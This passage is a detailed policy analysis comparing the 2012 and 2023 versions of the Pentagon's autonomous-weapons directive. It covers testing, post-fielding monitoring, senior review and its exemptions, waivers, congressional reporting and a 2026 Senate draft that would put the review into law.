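The gun can fire only at something it has first tracked. If an update accidentally let it go straight from searching to firing, the "no" at the end of the second row would become a "yes", and testers would see the dangerous change. Under both versions of the directive, each new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may require a new operational trial of the whole system.

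This method suits software whose states engineers can list, but it is less helpful with a system that learned to recognize targets from examples. Retraining such a system might change which objects the gun classifies as missiles without changing any cell of the matrix. The 2023 text no longer names regression tests. It calls for the "best-available DoD means and methods" and for a search for new states "and other relevant changes". Scharre approves of this flexibility because the technology is changing fast. However, it is easier to demand a named test than the best available one.

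The 2023 text also closes a gap by applying the testing rules to every weapon, whichever purchasing route it takes. Scharre points out that this includes weapons the Pentagon's central offices would not normally oversee. More detailed guidance has followed. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* of DAU, the university that trains the Pentagon's purchasing staff, lists a new instruction on operational testing in December 2024 and a guidebook on testing AI-enabled systems in February 2025.

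### Monitoring after fielding

The 2012 text required new tests when somebody changed the weapon. An unchanged weapon can also become less safe when its surroundings change. Suppose a drone attacks a model of truck that only the enemy's army uses, and a year later that army sells its old trucks to farmers. The drone's software works as well as it did in the trials, but the trial results no longer apply to the conditions in which it operates.

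The 2023 text requires the service that owns a weapon to monitor for changes in the weapon's design or operating environment that call for more testing. The department's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for collecting data on weapons in service. Scharre regards these clauses as a response to the brittleness of AI, meaning its tendency to fail abruptly in conditions that differ from its training. But the monitoring clause does not require units to stop using a weapon during the extra tests. Data collection and tests of later changes take place "as directed by" the director, so they depend heavily on an office whose staff the department has since cut.

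Another new requirement is that tests of weapons with AI confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram them with new data. The senior reviewers check for this before fielding. In the case of the trucks, engineers could then quickly correct the error by retraining the drone to distinguish farmers from soldiers, if the sensors allow it, or by removing that model of truck from its list of targets. The duty to retest can delay this, however, because every correction changes the software, and thorough trials can take far longer than the reprogramming.

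### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In the 2012 text, testing, training and the other measures "will ensure" the directive's three intended results. The 2023 text replaces "will ensure" with "will provide sufficient confidence in". Scharre calls this "a softer requirement". Human Rights Watch also considers it weaker and notes that "sufficient confidence" appears six times in the new text and never in the old one.

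That count is correct, but it makes the change look larger than it is. Only one of the six passages replaces the word "ensure". Another replaces a clause about testing weapons sufficiently "in order to minimize" failures. The other four concern the duty to monitor, which did not exist in 2012. "Ensure" also remains in the sentence that introduces the 2023 testing rules.

Human Rights Watch adds that the new wording suggests a weapon will be robust enough once the measures are complete. The old wording suggested this more strongly, since it presented the result as certain. No amount of testing can ensure that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts, so "sufficient confidence" describes what tests provide more accurately. However, the directive does not specify how much confidence is sufficient, which is a weakness of the new wording.

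House style may have contributed to the change. In an edition archived in 2016, the Department of Defense's *Writing Style Guide and Preferred Usage for DoD Issuances* advised drafters to avoid "ensure" when assigning responsibilities or describing procedures, because success is hard to measure. This can be only part of the explanation, because the guide suggested replacements such as "oversee" and "require", and the 2023 text still uses "ensure" in several places.

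The 2023 directive replaced "shall" with "will". Weapons "shall be designed" to allow appropriate levels of human judgment in the 2012 version and "will be designed" to do so in the 2023 version. Human Rights Watch reads "shall" as a legal obligation and "will" as a prediction. The Pentagon official at the January 2023 briefing said that this was not "an intentional change" and that the department was following its style guide.

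The documents support the official. The Department of War's *DoW Issuance Style Guide* (2025) prohibits "shall", reserves "must" for mandatory actions and defines "will" as "a required action in the future". The rule against "shall" is older than both versions of the directive. The Department of Defense's *General changes to all standards* (June 2012), a list of drafting rules, already replaced "shall" with "must" and "will". Five months later, Carter signed a directive full of "shall", presumably because its drafters had started under the old rules. Even that text used "will" for the central duty to test.

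The ban on "shall" does not explain one change. In 2012, people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons "must" do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, and in 2023 "must" became "will". The style guide would have allowed "must" to stay. It treats both words as requirements, so the duty is probably the same, but a reader without the guide could easily think it had become weaker.

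### What a clean test record can prove

A hypothetical example, with figures that do not come from the directive, shows what "sufficient confidence" might involve. Suppose testers put a weapon through 300 trials that represent its future use, and it never attacks the wrong target. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of 300 clean trials in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The testers can therefore state, at the usual 95 percent level of confidence, that the rate is below about 1 percent. They cannot claim a much lower rate, because a weapon that makes one mistake in every thousand engagements would pass this test only about three times out of four.

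As a general rule, *n* trials without an error support an error rate below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without an error. To show by trials alone that errors are "improbable" under Military Standard 882E, they would need about three million, if the standard's figure of one in a million is read as a rate per engagement. One wrong attack in 300 trials raises the upper limit on the error rate from about 1 percent to 1.6 percent.

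Testers can simulate 30,000 missile engagements on a computer, though they won't fire that many missiles at practice targets. The 2023 text encourages simulation, but the results apply to real engagements only as far as the simulation resembles them. Testers can also examine the design and test each component separately, which may justify more confidence than the trials alone.

The calculation assumes that errors in different engagements are independent. That assumption fails when all the weapons in a fleet run the same software. For example, suppose two fleets each have 200 drones, every drone makes one attack a day, and on average one attack in 10,000 hits the wrong target. In the first fleet the errors are unrelated, so one drone hits the wrong target about every 50 days. In the second fleet all the errors come from a shared fault, which a rare atmospheric condition triggers in every drone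 at once. That fleet works correctly for decades, and then all 200 drones attack the wrong targets on the same afternoon.

Trials are unlikely to reveal the second kind of fault unless they include the condition that triggers it, and 300 trials in ordinary weather provide almost no more information about it than one. Human crews with the same bad training can share errors too, but they differ from each other more than copies of a program do. The probability scale in 882E has a column for whole fleets, but it describes how often mishaps happen and has no separate entry for many mishaps at once. Neither version of the directive has a specific requirement for faults that a whole fleet shares.

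The calculation is also less reliable against an enemy who looks for faults, because random trials estimate how often a fault will appear by chance. If the enemy finds a radar signal that makes the drones mistake friendly trucks for hostile ones, it can transmit that signal at will, and an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may become an error in nearly every attack. The directive's requirement for tests against adaptive adversaries addresses this danger, as do the 2023 rules on cyber testing and on AI that resists spoofing. Such tests can find weaknesses, but finding none does not establish an error rate, because the enemy may search for longer or in a different place.

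Rapid reprogramming helps because a correction can reach every drone in the fleet within days, much faster than thousands of soldiers could be retrained, but any new fault in the correction will spread just as quickly.

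## Which weapons need senior review, and what the reviewers check

Every weapon under the directive must go through testing and a legal review. Some autonomous weapons also need the senior review, once before formal development (the development review) and again before fielding (the fielding review).

Formal development begins when a program has reduced its main technical risks and starts to engineer a product. The Pentagon calls this point "Milestone B" in its largest programs. Earlier laboratory research and experiments need no senior approval. The 2012 text did not define "formal development" or "fielding". The Department of Defense defined both in 2023. Its definition of fielding covers any operational use, even of a prototype, so a service cannot avoid the fielding review by calling the weapons it sends into combat a demonstration.

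The table compares the procedure in the 2023 text with the one that the Department of Defense set out in 2012.

| Step | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon with an intended use outside the exemptions | Autonomous weapon with an intended use outside the exemptions, even if it also has a semi-autonomous mode |
| Change to an approved weapon | No specific rule | New review if the change is substantial |
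| Exemption for semi-autonomous weapons | Yes, with a rule about lost communications on uncrewed platforms | Yes, if the weapon has no autonomous mode |
| Exemption for supervised defense of crewed sites and platforms | Local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks, with no human targets | Same, but for "materiel" targets and with networked defense added |
| Exemption for supervised defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | None | Yes, against materiel targets |
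| Exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel | Yes | Yes |
| Development reviewers | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Fielding reviewers | Same three | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
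| Checklist | Five items for development, six for fielding | Seven items for each |
| Waiver | For urgent need, but never of the legal review | For urgent need, with no stated exception |
| Advisory body | None | Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group |

### What triggers a review

The 2012 directive's senior review requirement mentioned semi-autonomous weapons, but its exemptions removed nearly all of them. The only ones that clearly still needed review were weapons on uncrewed platforms that might choose their own targets after losing contact with the operator, and a weapon that does this is autonomous anyway. Dropping the word "semi-autonomous" from the requirement in 2023 therefore changed very little.

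The more important 2023 rule is that a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes now needs senior review unless another exemption covers it. Scharre mentions the Patriot and the Navy's Aegis air-defense system as weapons with several modes, though both would normally be exempt as defenses of crewed bases and ships. The rule has more effect on weapons for attack. If the Army bought a drone like the Altius, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, the drone would probably need review even if the Army promised that operators would approve every strike.

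However, a service could argue that the flowchart in the same document exempts a weapon if the service has forbidden its operators to use the autonomous mode. The flowchart exempts any weapon that is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, while the policy section exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function" as an autonomous one. The policy section should prevail, since the flowchart is there only to "help determine" whether a weapon needs review.

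The 2023 text also requires a new review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures later "substantially differ" from what the officials approved. Suppose the Navy has approval for a drone that hunts enemy patrol boats on the open sea, then retrains it for a strait full of fishing boats. The Navy should have to apply again, because both the drone's software and its environment have changed. A small correction to the navigation software would not require a new review. People could easily disagree about whether changes between these extremes are substantial, especially when a weapon's software changes every few weeks.

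Scharre calls the rule "a particularly consequential addition". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, points out that the review also applies when a service adds autonomous functions to an existing weapon, even one that has been in use for years. Human Rights Watch suggests that these provisions could address the complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The 2012 text already required combatant commanders to get approval before modifying an exempt weapon to work outside its exemption, but it had no rule for an approved weapon that gradually turned into a different one.

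The 2012 directive did not require anyone to record why a weapon was exempt from review, so a program could skip the question. The 2023 version requires the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to make this record a requirement in the purchasing rules. Program staff should record which exemption applies before formal development and again before fielding. Inspectors can check the record later, though it does not prevent a bad decision.

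### The exemptions

Both versions exempt operator-supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases, ships and other places with people on them against "time-critical" or "saturation" attacks. A time-critical attack leaves too little time for a person to choose each target, and a saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the crew can handle. Horowitz (2025) argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that such defenses have existed for decades and that the ordinary review processes are enough to make them safe. The Patriots that shot down two friendly jets in 2003 had also been through the ordinary process, which weakens this argument. But requiring senior approval for every ship's defensive gun would take up a lot of the officials' time on familiar technology.

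The 2012 exemption ruled out "selecting humans as targets", while the 2023 one allows only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment. Scharre considers the substance unchanged, but there may be a small difference. Under the older wording, someone could argue that firing at a crewed boat amounts to selecting the people in it. That argument is harder to make under the newer wording, because a boat is equipment whether or not anyone is aboard.

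**Networked defense** expands the exemption because the weapon no longer has to be at the site it protects. A launcher 20 kilometers up the coast can defend an air base and still be exempt from senior review. Scharre notes that people next to a weapon can shut it down by hand if it malfunctions. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* describes how a launcher with nobody on site might still fire after the network fails. This may save the base from an attack that began with jamming, or may kill someone if the launcher has a fault.

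The exemption may not cover a launcher that keeps firing after it loses its only link to the operator. It applies only to operator-supervised weapons, which the glossary defines as *designed* to let operators stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, and such a launcher fits that definition poorly. A service could reply that the launcher was designed to let operators stop it, and that the enemy cut the link. Neither the 2012 nor the 2023 version has a specific rule for an autonomous weapon that loses contact.

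The exemption for defending **uncrewed vehicles and vessels** is new and much broader. Scharre notes that it omits the condition about local defense against time-critical or saturation attacks. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He argued that in enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the vehicle that carries it. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an automatic cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them even though no one had sought senior approval for the cannon.

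That reading stretches the word "defending" far, and officials in the ordinary purchasing process might well reject it. The vehicle must also be "operationally deployed" and an operator must supervise the weapon. But even on a modest reading, the wording exempts a gun that defends an uncrewed vessel against any attack, while a gun on a destroyer with 300 sailors aboard is exempt only if it is for stopping sudden or overwhelming attacks. One would expect the opposite, since no Americans would die if the uncrewed vessel were lost. The difference matters in a crisis, when it may be unclear whether an approaching aircraft is attacking.

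The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force is essentially the same in both versions. It covers weapons such as a jammer that blinds an enemy radar without damaging it.

### "Specific target group" and "target selection"

Purely semi-autonomous weapons are all exempt from senior review, so which weapons need it depends largely on how that category is defined. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but the 2012 glossary did not define that phrase. Stop Killer Robots' *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) took it to include "types of targets". On that reading, an operator could "select" every tank of a certain model in a province, and a drone that then found and destroyed them on its own would be semi-autonomous and exempt.

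The 2023 glossary rules this out by requiring a "discrete" group and excluding both general classes and specific types of target. Scharre considers this the most important clarification in the directive because it determines what an autonomous weapon is. It presumably matches what he and the other drafters meant in 2012. But a weapon that a program manager had treated as exempt under the looser reading now needs two rounds of approval. Some cases are still hard to classify, such as when a tank formation scatters before the drones arrive.

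The 2023 revision also changed the definition of "target selection" from the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged" to the "identification" of a target "for engagement". Identification may mean no more than recognizing something, without the decision that a determination involves.

Suppose a drone's software picks out a truck, marks it for attack and waits for the operator to approve. The operator selects the truck under the 2012 definition of target selection, because the operator decides to attack it, but under the 2023 definition the software has arguably selected it already. The drone should still count as semi-autonomous, because that category allows a weapon to identify "potential targets" as long as the operator decides whether to attack them.

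The new wording probably does not change any weapon's category. Its drafters may have wanted to avoid describing a machine as making determinations about the use of force. But the wording makes the boundary between categories harder to explain, because "identify" now appears both in the list of what a semi-autonomous weapon may do and in the definition of what it may not do.

### The officials who decide

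Under the 2012 directive, the same three officials conducted both reviews: the under secretary for policy, who handles strategy and relations with other countries; the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, who ran weapons purchases; and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking military officer.

Since 2023 the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff have taken part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the fielding review. These two posts were created in 2018, when the old acquisition post was divided. The drawback is that the official who accepted the technical plans has no vote on whether the finished weapon meets them.

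All three officials have to approve, so any of them can block a weapon. The 2012 directive required a service to submit its weapon to all three reviewers but named no single office to start the process. Scharre counts this among the old directive's problems. Requests now go to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which Horowitz directed when the department issued the revision.

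### The two checklists

The next table gives the checks in the 2023 text and marks what the revision added.

| Subject | Development review | Fielding review | New in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Equipment, doctrine and training have been shown to allow it | Planned use of the weapon, in the development review |
| Limits on engagements | The weapon keeps to the intended time, area and other limits, or stops or consults the operator | – | Area and other limits |
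| Risks to non-targets | The design and plan of use account for them | – | Whole item |
| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safety and security features are in place, along with a monitoring regime | Monitoring regime |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed the weapon and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly | Rapid reprogramming |
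| Training and controls | – | Operators have adequate training and readily understandable controls | – |
| AI, if any | Plans exist to follow the department's AI principles and strategy | Deployment and use will follow them | Whole item |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review | – |

Because of the addition about planned use, reviewers must consider how commanders plan to use a weapon as well as the weapon itself. A drone that attacks anything with a certain engine noise might leave enough room for human judgment if commanders plan to use it against submarines in deep water, but might not if they plan to use it in a harbor.

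Scharre welcomes the item on risks to non-targets, because much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than the intended target. But that item and the limit on geographic area appear only in the development review. This doesn't matter for a weapon that the department develops itself, which goes through both reviews. But the 2023 text requires both when the department will develop *and then* field a weapon, which suggests that a drone bought ready-made from a foreign company might need only the fielding review. The reviewers would then have no separate duty to check its risks to non-targets, although the tests and the legal review should catch some of them.

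In the fielding review, the reviewers must check that a monitoring regime is in place to detect changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures. If a unit later fits its drones with a new camera, for example, the images may differ from those on which the software learned to recognize trucks, and the reviewers cannot judge such a change in advance.

The 2023 directive also tightened both lists by changing "or" to "and". The 2012 reviewers had to ensure that a weapon minimized the "probability *or* consequences" of failures, and reviewers must now verify that it minimizes both. Under a literal reading of the older wording, reviewers could have approved a missile that seldom went astray but destroyed a whole street when it did. The "or" was probably a mistake, since the opening paragraph of the 2012 directive used "and".

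Horowitz describes the reviews as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist". This is mostly right, because ordinary weapons also need testing, training and a legal review. He adds that any weapon should be able to meet the requirements, and that a weapon that could not be used lawfully would fail even without the directive. But the senior review also requires three named people to confirm that the work was done, and they can refuse. No item on either list, in either version of the directive, concerns how a foreign government might react to the weapon's use.

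### The waiver

In both versions the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision changed the waiver in three ways.

The 2012 text named the three reviewers who could request a waiver and joined them with "and". The 2023 text names four officials, including both under secretaries who replaced the acquisition chief, and joins them with "or". Scharre infers that one of them can now request a waiver without the others' agreement. A reviewer who expects a colleague to block a weapon could therefore ask the deputy secretary for a waiver, though the deputy secretary would presumably want to hear the objection.

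The 2023 waiver also covers more of the directive. The 2012 waiver applied to the section of an enclosure that contained the checklists and repeated the approval requirement. It did not mention the paragraph in the main policy that separately required approval, so a lawyer could have argued that the three officials still had to give their approval. The 2023 waiver mentions the equivalent paragraph, which removes this doubt.

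The third change is that the 2023 waiver no longer makes an exception for "the requirement for a legal review", as the 2012 waiver did. Another paragraph of the 2023 text, to which the waiver does not apply, still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons they intend to buy or modify. Other directives on purchasing and the law of war also require these reviews.

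Suppose a war has begun and the Navy wants to field an autonomous torpedo within a week. The vice chairman requests a waiver and the deputy secretary grants it. Under the 2012 text, the Navy would still have needed to complete the legal review on the fielding checklist, in coordination with the department's general counsel. Under the 2023 text, Navy lawyers must still review the torpedo, but the checklist no longer requires them to coordinate with the general counsel, and the three senior officials do not have to verify that the review took place. The general counsel keeps a broader role in "significant legal issues" and might still get involved. Fielding an unlawful weapon in an emergency remains prohibited, but the directive no longer requires a second set of lawyers to be involved when the Navy's own lawyers would be under great pressure to finish quickly.

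The waiver also does not cover testing or the requirement to allow appropriate levels of human judgment. But neither version sets an end date for a waiver or requires the officials to conduct the missed review after the emergency. Human Rights Watch counts the waiver among the directive's "significant loopholes".

### The Working Group and the flowchart

The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to prepare the reviews. The under secretary for policy appoints its chair. The group's members represent that office, the two other under secretaries, the general counsel, the chief digital and AI officer and the director of operational test and evaluation. The Joint Staff sends people from its directorates for strategy, communications and cyber, and force structure, along with the chairman's legal counsel. Every member must be a federal employee or a service member on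 active duty.

The Army, Navy and Air Force have no seats of their own, which is reasonable because they are usually the applicants. They can ask the group whether a weapon needs review and which problems the reviewers are likely to raise. But the group answers only when asked, so a service that wrongly believes its weapon is exempt may never consult it.

The group advises the senior officials, who make the decision. It could still have considerable influence, because an under secretary has little time to study a drone's software and will depend on what the staff have found. Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that the group's usefulness would depend heavily on who sat on it and how the department used it. He pointed out that a submarine-hunting drone, a huge swarm and an armed robot dog differ greatly in their risks and defensive value.

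The flowchart reduces the exemptions to four yes-or-no questions:

1. Does an earlier approval cover the weapon, or will it serve only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends crewed platforms or installations from time-critical or saturation attacks on them, by targeting materiel?
3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels by targeting materiel?
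4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel?

A weapon needs the senior review only if all four answers are no. Otherwise, it goes through the ordinary purchasing process. If the reviewers refuse approval, the service may not develop or field the weapon. Scharre calls the chart "very helpful". The chart leaves out the waiver and the condition that an uncrewed vehicle must be operationally deployed, so a program manager who used it alone could get a wrong answer.

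### Three weapons under both versions

The Phalanx gun on a crewed warship is clearly exempt from senior review under both versions of the directive, because it defends the ship against saturation missile attacks under an operator's supervision. The operator switches on its automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than people can track, and can switch it off again. Horowitz uses the Phalanx as his example of an autonomous weapon that needs no senior review.

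Suppose the Navy puts the same gun on an uncrewed vessel, with an operator watching from a base on land. The 2012 exemption for onboard defense covered only "manned platforms", so the Navy would have needed approval both before formal development and before fielding. Under the 2023 text it needs neither, as long as the vessel is on an operational deployment, the gun targets equipment and the operator can really intervene. The last condition could be difficult to meet. If the satellite link takes two seconds to carry a warning to the operator and two more to carry the order back, the gun may fire before the operator can stop it. The Navy would still have a strong reason to describe the supervision as adequate, because an unsupervised weapon loses the exemption.

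Under the 2012 text, the status of a **loitering munition that hunts radars by type**, such as the Harpy drone, depended on what "specific target group" meant. If all radars of one type in the area counted as a group that the operator had selected, the munition was semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. Otherwise, it was an autonomous weapon for attack and needed the review. Under the 2023 text, a type of target is not a group, so the munition needs the review. It would need another review if the Army later added new kinds of radar to its library and the new target set went substantially beyond what the officials had approved.

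The radar-seeking missiles that fighter pilots have used for decades show how small the difference between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons can be. Horowitz told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that a pilot who believes there is an enemy radar ahead fires the missile, which later turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises the missile after launch, and the radar might be on the roof of a school. Horowitz classes the missile as semi-autonomous. It may carry a seeker similar to the loitering munition's, but the pilot has a particular radar in mind, while the people who launch the munition know only what kind of radar they want to destroy.

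### Stricter, looser or only clearer

Most analysts agreed with Horowitz that the 2023 procedure was clearer but not fundamentally different. Kahn found it "substantively not that different from the original". Scharre thought the essence of the review process was largely unchanged, although he identified several additions that matter. Human Rights Watch saw the extra review requirements as an improvement. It noted that the revision had loosened the rules for weapons that target equipment, but accepted that an exemption for local defense "may be legitimate". Its objections to the new wording were mainly about definitions and terms.

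The three weapons suggest that the revision is clearer overall, but not in every part. For the loitering munition, it settled a question that the 2012 text had left open. For the uncrewed vessel, it reduced the requirement from two senior approvals to none, which is a change in policy, not just a clarification. Uncrewed vessels and vehicles are also among the platforms that the Pentagon most wants to build, so the exemption is significant. The longer checklists and the rule on modified weapons make the procedure stricter, but only for weapons that have to go through it.

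Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the revision was "meant to give a green light to commanders and project managers", because they now know which steps to take and which criteria to meet. Kahn reports that some leaders in the department had treated the old review as a de facto barrier to autonomous weapons. If those leaders avoided such projects because they did not understand the rules, a clear procedure could lead to more autonomous weapons even where the rules became stricter. For this reason, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected that the directive "is not a policy of self-restraint". But under the old text, a program could also more easily have missed the review, because nobody had to record whether the review applied.

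## Use of the reviews, oversight by Congress and the 2026 order to revise

The public knows very little about how the Pentagon has used the senior review. According to an official statement in 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, no weapon had yet needed the review. In 2023 the department refused to discuss particular cases.

A count of zero has several possible explanations. The services may have bought only exempt weapons, such as automatic defenses for ships and missiles that attack a chosen target. They may have avoided autonomous weapons because they saw the review as a barrier, as Kahn reported of some leaders. Or a program may have wrongly treated its weapon as exempt, which was easy before 2023 because nobody had to record the reason. In that case, the review would have failed in its main purpose.

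The question became more pressing in August 2023, when Kathleen Hicks, who had approved the 2023 text, announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years. Its main purpose was to offset China's advantage in numbers. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, pointed to "immense technological and personnel challenges" in developing and buying the systems. Hicks said that a human would always be responsible for the use of force. This does not rule out autonomous weapons, because a commander who launches a drone can be responsible for its attack without having approved the target.

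Even a weapon's name is little help in telling whether it needs senior review. In 2024 the department announced that it would buy the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition, through Replicator. If an operator picks each target, a munition like this is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. If a software update later lets it pick targets itself, it probably does need one, but its entry on a list of purchases would be the same.

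NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes the department as maintaining, in June 2026, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such rule, and the statement, taken literally, is hard to reconcile with the automatic mode of the Phalanx gun. The department may have meant only that a person always activates the weapon, or it may have meant that a person has approved every attack so far. An outsider cannot check either claim.

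Some of this secrecy is reasonable. If the Pentagon announced that a certain drone had passed the review, an enemy would learn that the drone can probably attack without a radio link, so jamming might not stop it. A yearly count of approvals, refusals and waivers would reveal much less, but the department does not appear to publish one. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive.

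Without figures, outsiders cannot tell how strict the review is, and even a count would need explanation. For example, if officials had considered ten weapons and approved all ten, they might be approving whatever the services send them, or the working group might already have persuaded the services to drop twenty bad proposals.

The public record also doesn't show whether the reviewers consider escalation. Neither checklist includes it, but the under secretary for policy might well raise it. The department may therefore already weigh the risk in some cases without having written it down, but if nobody raises it, a weapon could pass both reviews without anyone having considered it.

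### What Congress has required

Section 251 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2024, the annual defense policy law, requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees within 30 days after changing the directive, describe the change and explain the reasons. Because the notice comes after the change, the committees can object but cannot stop it in advance.

Section 1066 of the fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The report must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver and those still under review. The fiscal 2026 act added a requirement to notify the committees of waivers.

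These laws give some members of Congress information that the public lacks, but they don't cover weapons that a service has judged exempt. If the Army wrongly classed a radar-hunting drone as semi-autonomous, the drone would never reach the reviewers, would need no waiver and would appear in none of these reports. The committees could ask for the program's record of the exemption, but only if they suspected a problem.

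At least one bill would have required the Pentagon to assess the risk of escalation every year. *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation AWARE Act One Pager* (2024), a summary from Senator Welch's office, lists "bias towards escalation" among the risks to be assessed in AI-enabled weapons, targeting systems and the decision-support software behind them. It lists dependability, cybersecurity and civilian harm separately, so the bill's sponsors evidently did not think that a dependable weapon was automatically safe in a crisis. The bill would not have prohibited any weapon, and Congress did not pass it.

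### The Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed putting the review into law in its draft of the fiscal 2027 authorization act. If enacted, the provision would prevent the department from abolishing the review by rewriting the directive. The draft also largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

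The draft also sets conditions meant to make "appropriate levels of human judgment" more specific. A system would have to let operators supervise it, intervene in or end an engagement, and take manual control through a fail-safe. It would also have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it, and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. A drone like the Harpy, which searches on its own after launch, would have trouble meeting these conditions.

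Another provision would create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This could be very useful. For example, a record of any harmless misidentifications before the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 might have exposed the problem. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the repository in a statement by Rocco in *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*. But if a ship's automatic defenses correctly destroy a rival's drone and the rival responds with a missile, the incident might never enter the repository, because it involves no failure, unintended behavior or near miss.

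Operators are the people most likely to notice near misses. A 2026 bill by U.S. Senator Mark Kelly, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act*, would let them report doubts about a weapon's reliability or its controls "without fear of reprisal". It would also require regular checks that they can still identify targets manually. The committee adopted substantial portions of the bill, according to the Arms Control Association.

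Most of the committee's language follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced on 8 June. The Republican majority accepted it into the draft. The bill copies much of the directive but departs from it in several places, and the final law may differ from both.

| Subject | 2023 text | Coons-Reed bill |
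|---|---|---|
| What needs review | Autonomous weapons outside the exemptions | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities outside the exemptions |
| First review | Three officials, before formal development | Under secretary for research and engineering, before prototyping or formal development |
| Second review | Three officials, before fielding | Same under secretary, in consultation with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
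| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years, including for "substantially similar" variants |
| Testing of exempt weapons | Required | Not required by the bill |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary can waive the senior review | Under secretary can temporarily waive the updated legal review |
| Reports to Congress | None in the directive | Yearly until 2037 |

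The most important difference is that the Coons-Reed bill gives no part in the reviews to the under secretary for policy, who can block a weapon under the directive. The Pentagon's chief technologist would be in charge. That official is well placed to judge whether a drone can recognize a truck, but has less reason to know how the Chinese government would react if the drone destroyed a Chinese truck.

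The three-year limit is stricter than the directive in one respect, because even an unchanged weapon would eventually need a new review, which would cover slow changes in its surroundings. But three years is a long time for software that programmers update every few weeks, so the limit would work best alongside the directive's rule on substantial changes.

The bill's exemptions also free weapons from its testing rules, because those rules apply only to systems that the general policy covers. The Patriot, for example, would normally be exempt. The directive would still require the Army to test it, but the department could change that requirement without asking Congress.

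The bill also sets out a way to approve weapons that no person continuously monitors. The secretary would first have to put the weapon through the review and find it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would then notify the defense committees, and any one of them could object within 30 days. It is sensible to compare a particular weapon with supervised alternatives, since supervision can make things worse if a tired operator overrides a correct decision. The comparison would be hard to make, though, when the supervised alternative has years of combat records and the new weapon has only trials.

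The bill's definition of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is odd because the two levels it lists for weapons are levels of risk and do not specify what a person has to decide. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to human life or safety "should the system fail to act as designed", and a Level 2 weapon poses moderate to high risk. A gun that might mistakenly shoot down a rival's uncrewed drone over open water could end up in Level 1, for the same reason that Military Standard 882E rates the mishap as negligible. The words "as designed" are also narrower than the directive's "as intended or designed" and might not cover a mistake like the downing of the Tornado.

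The items that the reviewers would check closely follow the directive's own lists, and none of them concerns how another government might respond.

The committee's draft would address the most extreme form of escalation by prohibiting the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not prohibit AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, although Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed that prohibition in a separate bill. The draft also covers only the final decision, not the clashes between drones, ships or aircraft that might lead a president to it.

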